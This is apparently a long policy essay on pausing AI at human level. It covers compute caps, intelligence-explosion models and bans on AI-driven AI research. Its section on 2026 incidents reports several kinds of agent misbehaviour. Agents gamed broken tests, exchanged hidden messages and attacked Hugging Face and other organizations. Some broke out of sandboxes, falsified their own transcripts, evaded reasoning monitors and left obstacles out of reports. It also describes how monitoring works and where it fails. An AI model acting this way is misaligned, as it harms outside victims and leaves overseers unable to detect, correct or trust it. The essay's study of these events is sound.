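Copies of a model think alike. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three models, and concluded that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. When people pool independent guesses, many of their errors cancel out, but copies share many of theirs. If the errors of n advisers have an average correlation of ρ, their pooled judgment is as good as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies judge about as well as ten independent advisers, and adding another million barely improves their judgment.

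The formula applies only when copies pool their opinions, and most of the copies on Bun each did a different piece of work. Copies also don't share every error. Sumner's reviewers caught serious bugs that other copies of the same model had just written. For anyone trying to control the copies, their similarity is more of a danger than a reassurance, because if the model's values are bad, every copy has them. Kokotajlo worried that nobody yet knows how to choose the values of those ten minds.

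Copies can also be hard to coordinate. About two minutes after Sumner set them to work on all 1,448 files, they started undoing one another's changes. Giving each copy its own version of the project would have filled the disk, so he divided the copies into four groups and banned the commands that had caused the trouble. The machine still ran out of space and crashed several times. Human teams have similar problems, but Sumner could resolve the conflicts between copies by changing the instructions for all of them at once.

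Some work can't be divided among copies. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, a job gets done 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n) times faster when a share p of it is split among n workers. If 90% of a job can be split, even a million copies can't make it ten times faster. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Bun was unusually easy to divide because it came in separate files, the old program served as a specification for the new one, and tests could check the result. Developing a medicine or negotiating a treaty is much harder to split up. Running the copies faster speeds up steps that must be done in sequence, but not steps that wait for a person or an experiment. A company in a hurry has a reason to cut human checks when they are the slow step.

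Estimates of how fast returns diminish differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, includes a guess that staff would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress. One of Anthropic's estimates implied a factor of about forty. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside and found that progress had roughly doubled. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is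 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

There may also be too few computers to run all the copies that people want. According to a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A shortage would make each copy more expensive, though the companies that own the machines could still keep as many as they liked for themselves.

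The best argument for permitting such a workforce is that governments already deal with large organizations of able people. Many companies employ more than 30,000 people, and governments control them fairly well with licenses, audits, taxes and courts. An AI workforce should be easier to govern in some ways, because its operator can record everything it does, check each action in advance and switch off every copy at once, which no employer can do with staff.

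But organizations are governable partly because their members are separate people, who leak documents, resign, refuse illegal orders and want to stay out of prison. Copies of one model may do none of this. A company also takes years to hire 30,000 people, while an operator with enough hardware can start 30,000 copies almost immediately. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky doubts that people could rely on switching the machines off, because copies could find human allies to rent servers for them, or pretend to be doing their assigned work. The comparison with a company seems fair for tens of thousands of copies under one well-monitored operator, but no existing organization is much of a guide to how hundreds of millions of copies would behave.

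### Limits on running

If the danger grows with the number and speed of copies, an agreement could limit how developers run models as well as how they train them. Aguirre wants hard caps on the computation used for both, to keep AI from becoming too powerful or too fast.

A cap on the total FLOP/s available to a model restricts both the number of copies and their speed, whereas a limit on only one would leave the owner free to increase the other. Under a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s, a model that needs 10^15 for human speed could run as 1,000 copies at that speed or as about 100 at ten times the speed. Inspectors would also find it easier to count chips than copies, which are only software. Aguirre points out that only a few companies make the specialized hardware, so governments could enforce limits through the supply chain.

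A fixed cap would soon become too loose. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap that allows 1,000 copies today will allow about 240,000 in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering it, and each time they would take computing power away from paying customers. The number of copies allowed under the cap would also vary widely with the model and its task. By Aguirre's figures, 10^20 FLOP/s is enough for one copy of o3 working on puzzles or for as many as 100,000 copies writing text.

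It is also hard to distinguish many copies serving separate customers from many copies working as a team. Amodei notes that the copies can act independently on unrelated tasks, and he adds in his 2024 essay that they can also work together as people do. A million copies answering a million customers' letters are much less worrying than ten thousand working on a single weapon, but a cap on total computation would restrict the first group more. Lawmakers could instead limit how many copies may share a task or exchange messages. To enforce that limit, inspectors would need to see what the copies are doing, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

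Even a very low cap carries a risk. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky applies Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to a world that restricts human-level AI to a tiny part of its computers, because anyone who could buy or rent enough of the remaining machines could create a large number of copies. A thief who stole the weights, or a single copy that escaped its developer's systems, might do the same. The cap would therefore have to cover every large data center, including those not licensed to run the model, and developers would have to guard the weights closely. With that coverage, a cap could keep a permitted model at the scale of a company for some years.

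A speed limit could also give supervisors time to step in. Anthropic's monitor checks each action before it happens, usually within seconds, so it delays the agents only slightly. But Anthropic would have needed about 100,000 full-time reviewers to have a person spend one minute on each of the billion decisions its agents made in August. Slowing the agents enough for people to check everything would remove most of the reason to run 30,000 of them, so companies that run permitted models on this scale will have to leave most of the checking to other software.

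## How AI that does AI research could shorten the gap

A company with thousands of copies of a human-level AI can set them to almost any work that people do at a computer, including designing better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, it could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) states explicitly what Good only implied, that the process can repeat. Each system builds a better successor, which is also better at building AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

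Good's argument started with a machine that was already superintelligent, but AI could begin to speed up its own development much earlier. Aguirre thinks the critical threshold is AI that does AI research as well as human researchers do, and that runaway self-improvement would probably follow. A law that permits human-level AI would permit that system, so it would set the limit at the point where progress may speed up most.

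Until AI reaches human level, the steps that people still do limit the pace of a whole research project, as Amdahl's law predicts. That limit disappears once AI can do every step. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, estimates how many AI researchers a company would then have. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million AI researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The comparison assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than current models.

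### The feedback model

Economists describe the process with an equation that they first used for innovation in general:

dS/dt = S^(1−b) × E^a

S is the quality of AI software, measured, for example, by how much work a fixed set of computers can do with it, and E is research effort. The number a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

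If AI does all the research and the number of computers stays the same, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a−b). The growth rate increases as the software improves only if r = a/b is more than 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before.

Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling takes four months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take only about 31 months in total. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress slows.

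| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 months | 1.1 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 0.8 | 4 months | 14 months | 81 months | 34 years |

At r = 1.2 the second thousandfold gain takes less than six months, while at r = 0.8 it takes about 27 years. Yet for most of the first year an inspector would struggle to tell the two cases apart, because the first two doublings take 7.5 months at r = 1.2 and 8.6 months at r = 0.8. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of current algorithmic progress that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, or from a doubling every 6.6 months to one every 3.6 months. Measurements that rough would not reveal a difference of one month.

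The equation also treats improvement as continuous, though new AI systems arrive one generation at a time. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time between generations shrinks toward zero fast enough. If that time never falls below some minimum, growth may still be faster than any exponential, but it stays finite. A large training run now takes three months or more, so such a minimum probably applies to AI, though developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

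A minimum time between generations would not help inspectors much. If a new model appears every three months and progress speeds up, each jump in capability is bigger than the last. A safety margin works only if inspectors can find a model inside it, and a big enough jump would take a developer straight from a permitted model to a superintelligence. Ord similarly warns that larger jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

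The meaning of S matters to a lawmaker too. If S measures only how little computation it takes to run a model, the equation predicts vast numbers of copies of the same model, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". None of those copies would break a law that limits the capability of a single copy. If S instead measures how little computation it takes to train a model of a given capability, each improvement lets the developer train a more capable model on the same machines, and the law would apply. Chan and colleagues use the same equation for both cases, but they admit that it may be wrong to treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of researchers.

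### How long the gap might last

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025, in work published by Epoch AI. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and two of the three 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues report extend well below 1, one to 0.38. Averaging the central estimates gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's progress at the present pace would then take five weeks.

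That value of a is somewhat suspect. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. In the original economic model, as Ord describes it, a is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way. If a were 1 and b stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. This doesn't refute the calculation, since a lower estimate of a might come with a lower b, but it shows how easily the answer changes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, because compute and research staff grew in the same years, the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from more computers. They also give reasons why r may be higher than estimated. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

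Forethought, a research organization, has tried to estimate the total acceleration. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as the DeepMind researchers estimate, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain in effective compute.

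Davidson and Houlden illustrate a millionfold gain with a guess by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In their example, a company begins with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It ends with 30 million systems, each much better than any human researcher and thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Even the starting workforce might meet DeepMind's standard for superintelligence, if the work could be divided among the copies. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that how far software can improve is much more uncertain than their model assumed.

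The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined a short gap in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, summarizes the scenario as a rise from roughly AGI to superintelligence within a single year. In the scenario, AI begins 2027 carrying out research tasks under human direction, then pursues its own open-ended research on thousands of chips, and finally learns to improve itself faster than people can follow. The scenario describes one possible future and doesn't by itself show how likely that future is.

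Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 were more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could take over all the research without making progress three times faster if improvements were getting harder to find.

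None of these figures is strictly the time from human level to superintelligence, because nobody knows how many doublings separate the two. Still, an agreement that needs several years' warning would fail in the fast cases, and the people who have studied those cases most closely consider them a real possibility.

### Computers, data and other brakes

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute to train the final versions of its models, and nearly all the rest for experiments. If a company gained a million more researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait for computing time.

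Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a number, σ, to measure how easily research labor can replace compute. If σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute eventually achieves almost nothing. An intelligence explosion without more compute would then be possible only if each improvement in AI software made the next one so much easier that a fixed human staff would also have produced an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion on existing computers remains possible. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the prices of labor and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

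Much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that a takeoff through software alone is impossible. Better algorithms wouldn't solve this problem, as Chan and colleagues explain, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-scale training in the same proportion. But developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. AI systems doing research might improve those predictions, design experiments that need less compute, or look for ideas that need little testing. However, some of the best ideas bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brings relatively small gains when training uses little compute.

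Whether compute is the bottleneck affects the choice of law. If it is, a cap on the total FLOP/s a company may use would slow its AI research as well as limit the number of AI copies it can run. If it isn't, AI researchers working under the cap could keep finding ways to do more with each operation. A compute shortage could also ease over time, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes software improvement as one of three feedback loops. Loops that involve hardware would be easier for governments to monitor, and they are slower because factories take years to build.

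A shortage of data may also slow progress, though less in AI research than in most fields. An agent can check much of the work as quickly as it could in mathematics or programming, since it can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved.

AI might therefore get very good at the parts of research that computers can check and remain mediocre at the rest. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a spurt of progress that then stalls. If training a model takes two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

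If progress accelerates unevenly, AI could become superhuman at mathematics and programming years before it does at everything else. That would partly suit those who want to hold a line, but it would also create a legal problem. An AI that was brilliant at AI research but poor at law, medicine and management would be below human level "across most domains", the kind of test that bills in Congress use. Its developer could run it legally, and it might build the system that the law was meant to prevent.

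### AI research in 2026

The leading companies have already handed much of their programming to AI. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues treat this increase as evidence of rapid automation. However, Anthropic's own models did the rating, and AI may be completing the easier work, in which case its share of the progress would be smaller than its share of the work.

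Companies' spending may be more informative, because few companies pay for tools that don't help. An OpenAI chart that Willison reproduced shows the median researcher's daily use of AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. In July, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies may be overspending out of excitement, but they know more than outsiders about what the agents achieve.

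AI also seems to be improving at research judgment, which skeptics often name as the skill it lacks. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 beat the researchers half the time, while a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat them 64% of the time. Another automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

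GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people finish in hours or days. METR tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model the fastest. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR let six models continue from an already excellent version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and that AI agents have so far made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and notes that several prominent researchers think AI is picking only the low-hanging fruit.

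Cunningham and colleagues combined the evidence in a rough test of whether AI progress has begun to accelerate by itself, without more people or computers. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which is the r of the feedback model and which they set at 1;
- the rise in research effort when AI becomes slightly more capable, which nobody has measured;
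- the rise in capability when algorithms improve, which they estimate at 6.5.

To pass the test, a developer's research productivity must rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each point its models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's common scale for models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

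To estimate how close Anthropic is to the threshold of 15% per point, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff said it made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, since it comes from the staff's own impressions.

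But this reassuring conclusion assumes that r is 1. If r is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, and Anthropic's 9% is already above it. The two sets of estimates define research effort somewhat differently, so this doesn't prove that a takeoff has begun, but the conclusion depends on a value that nobody knows to within a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the gain per point seems to be rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them list several bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration, find overwhelming evidence for none of them, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

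AI progress can speed up a lot without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, which would by itself cut the time between human-level AI and superintelligence by about half. A self-sustaining acceleration would keep shortening that time.

### Banning AI that improves AI

If the gap is short because AI can do AI research, a government could permit human-level AI but forbid using it for such research. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports on a bill by Representative Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. *A Narrow Path*, a plan to hold off superintelligence for 20 years, contains a similar ban.

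Lawmakers would first have to decide what counts as self-improvement. METR found that experts disagree, with some counting any contribution by AI to better AI and others only a process that AI runs entirely without people. The broad definition would make it a crime for an Anthropic engineer to let Claude correct a line of code, while the narrow one would allow everything that companies do now and apply only once no people were involved. AI has also entered the work gradually, so there is no obvious point at which the law should begin to apply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff wrote everything themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that edited whole files.

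Ordinary programming and AI research also use the same tools and often the same code. A faster way to load data helps a weather model as much as a language model. Claude's rewrite of Bun was routine work on a general-purpose program, but if Anthropic's researchers use tools that run on Bun, it sped up AI research too. An agent can even improve an AI system without training anything, by rewriting the harness around it. An inspector who read every line of an agent's code often couldn't tell what it was for.

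The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that during the Sanders–Casar bill's pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10^25 operations, whether a person or a machine did the work. The bill's permanent ban would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Skilled people can help create superintelligence, and human-level AI does most cognitive work about as well as they do, so that clause, read literally, could forbid human-level AI altogether and undo the compromise.

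A workable rule would probably be based on things inspectors can check, such as what AI agents can access, and not on the purpose of the work. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. A law could bar agents from accessing training code and model weights at the few companies that train the most capable systems, and auditors could check the access records. Researchers could still ask a chatbot for advice and copy its answer by hand, as Anthropic's researchers did a few years ago, but their own speed would then limit the pace of the work.

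A regulator could also require companies to report how much of their research compute AI agents use, and cap that amount. OpenAI's statement about its coding agents shows that a company can measure this. No company currently has to report it, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs. Chan and colleagues want companies to report such figures to governments and outside auditors. They also suggest placing auditors inside some companies and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. The limit on capabilities would cover every method of improvement, including those nobody has thought of yet, but it would rely on measurements of general ability, which have proved unreliable.

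These rules would work better against large companies with known data centers than against a government that ran a secret project, or a company that moved its agents to a subsidiary and called the work ordinary software development. How easily a secret project could be detected depends on the compute dispute. If AI researchers need huge experiments, the project would need a huge data center, which is hard to hide, but if small experiments are enough, it could go unnoticed among the world's ordinary computers.

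A strict ban would also stop work that supporters of a pause may want to continue. The nine agents that outdid two human researchers in Anthropic's April experiment were working on AI safety, and a pause at human level is meant to give such research time to catch up. Lawmakers could exempt safety work, but a better way to train a model to follow instructions also makes a better product, so companies would have good reason to describe their projects as safety research.

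A rule on access and compute could probably stop companies from handing their research over to millions of copies of an AI, though it could not stop every use of AI in AI research. Human researchers would continue their work, so the gap would still narrow, and regulators would still have to lower any limit on training compute as algorithms improved.

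## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show about governing near-human systems

Rules on access and compute work only if companies can control the systems that the law permits, and will stop when they lose control. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of AI agents for a time, and both halted some of their work as a result. People who want to pause at human level think governments could manage near-human systems for years. These events are the closest thing yet to a test of that claim, but only a partial one, because no treaty limited what the companies could build.

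### Whether today's systems are near human level

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. He was also advertising his product, since he added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

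Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In a post quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus calls Astra pretty impressive and mentions several reports that it is a genuine advance. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he still thinks it falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, because progress in areas such as programming doesn't show general ability. According to Diario TI, Marcus estimates that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

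Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of those criteria, which come from a bet, look more like superintelligence than AGI. It accuses critics of raising the standard for AGI as AI improves. If experts likewise raised the standard for "human-level" under a treaty that permitted human-level AI, the treaty would permit more capable systems every few years without anyone amending it.

The ARC Prize Foundation had the most direct evidence, since it ran the puzzles on which Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To measure efficiency, the foundation had about 500 members of the public attempt the puzzles and counted their moves. Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels when the harness let it use OpenAI's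 context-management features. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. It still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economists' argument that real interest rates should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which makes borrowing more expensive. But interest rates only test whether investors expect explosive growth, and a system could match skilled staff at most work while still spreading through the economy slowly.

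Astra probably belongs near Aguirre's expert-competitive grade. It matches or beats experts on many set problems, but OpenAI's models still fail at some research tasks that take experienced people hours or days. That is close enough to human level for the events of 2026 to count as evidence about governing near-human systems. In the same week, Astra was judged both to have reached AGI and to meet at most a fifth of the criteria for it. That dispute is also evidence, because inspectors enforcing a treaty that permitted AI only up to human level would have had no agreed way to decide whether OpenAI had reached the limit.

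### What went wrong

On 8 July OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. More than 50 had joined within a few hours, and by the end of 13 July the group had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. On 11 July this grew into an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

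METR found that agents joined the attack even though their recorded reasoning showed they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one stayed out because it judged the activity malicious, according to an extract in a LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its technical report of August 2026.

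On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured evaluations, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The incident that took longest to discover happened in June, when OpenAI's AI accessed a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance program mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in September. Also in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

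### What the companies stopped

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results.

| Company | What it stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August | Until 28 August |
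| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Never released; a successor followed on 17 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pauses to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every use of tools in training and testing.

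The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

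OpenAI ended its September pause after setting teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. Some agents reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and the company repaired the faults before it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

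The companies also made promises. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to pace itself and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

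Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The company still halted some training environments that summer. Companies may stop part of their work to repair a specific fault even after giving up a promise to stop all of it.

### The case that governance worked

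Engineers make any new technology safer by investigating its accidents and repairing what failed, and much of that happened in 2026. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work in its offices for six days in total. It gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they needed more. In its report, METR calls this an excellent precedent.

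The outsiders also corrected the account of the agents' motive. The Decoder had reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers more carefully would not remove that motive.

OpenAI then stopped valuable work at what it calls great cost, and there are signs that the repairs helped. It built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July evaluation, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI withheld a later version that did not stay within its limits reliably enough. No law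 required this, and the company was competing hard with Anthropic at the time.

The company also reviewed past activity for earlier failures, which led it to inform more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents, The Straits Times reports. The September tests revealed a flaw in a widely used data compression tool that the tool's maintainers have since fixed.

For supporters of a pause at human level, the most important fact is that these failures were survivable. Agents of roughly expert ability broke into real organizations, people found out, and the developers could still switch the agents off and study what had happened. A much more capable system might not leave them that chance. Supporters therefore see 2026 as a reason to stay near human level for some years, where people can still learn from their mistakes. One of the three investigators also values the warning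 but doubts there will be many more. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

### The case that it failed

Companies were slow to discover the incidents in every case with known dates. OpenAI took nine days to connect the July attack with its own agents and about two months to learn of the Medicare access. Anthropic disclosed its earliest incidents more than three months after they happened. These delays matter because hundreds of agents needed only about three days to find one another, divide up the work and attack another company. If a treaty relied on companies to report violations, governments would learn of them after they were over.

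The records that investigators need may also be unreliable. Agents in the July incident looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the changes were small. METR had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found a weakness that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

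The July investigation was also not fully independent. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But METR also admits that its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. A reader in the LessWrong discussion called the terms extremely restrictive and suggested that companies be legally required to accept investigations of serious incidents.

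The pauses were short, and stronger models soon followed. OpenAI announced its slowdown on 18 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards. Under the company's rules, then, a dangerous level of ability leads to more precautions but not a halt.

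The same thing happened in November with self-improvement, the ability that matters most for the length of the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The card also reports that the model shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it is being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for publishing this but doubts that its precautions would be enough when it mattered most.

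These findings weaken the evidence that the repairs worked. Astra's perfect result came from a test that its developer designed, and Mowshowitz says Astra was already highly aware of evaluations. A model that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it. Within weeks, OpenAI was withholding the next version because it didn't reliably stay within its authority.

Both cases rest on solid facts, but the repairs show only that a company can find and fix particular faults. Stable governance would also require detection to improve at least as fast as the models do, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI took nine days to identify an attack and now aims for an alert within half an hour, but its models have become better at evading one of the methods it depends on. Four months is too short a time to tell whether detection will keep up.

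### From company pauses to a binding agreement

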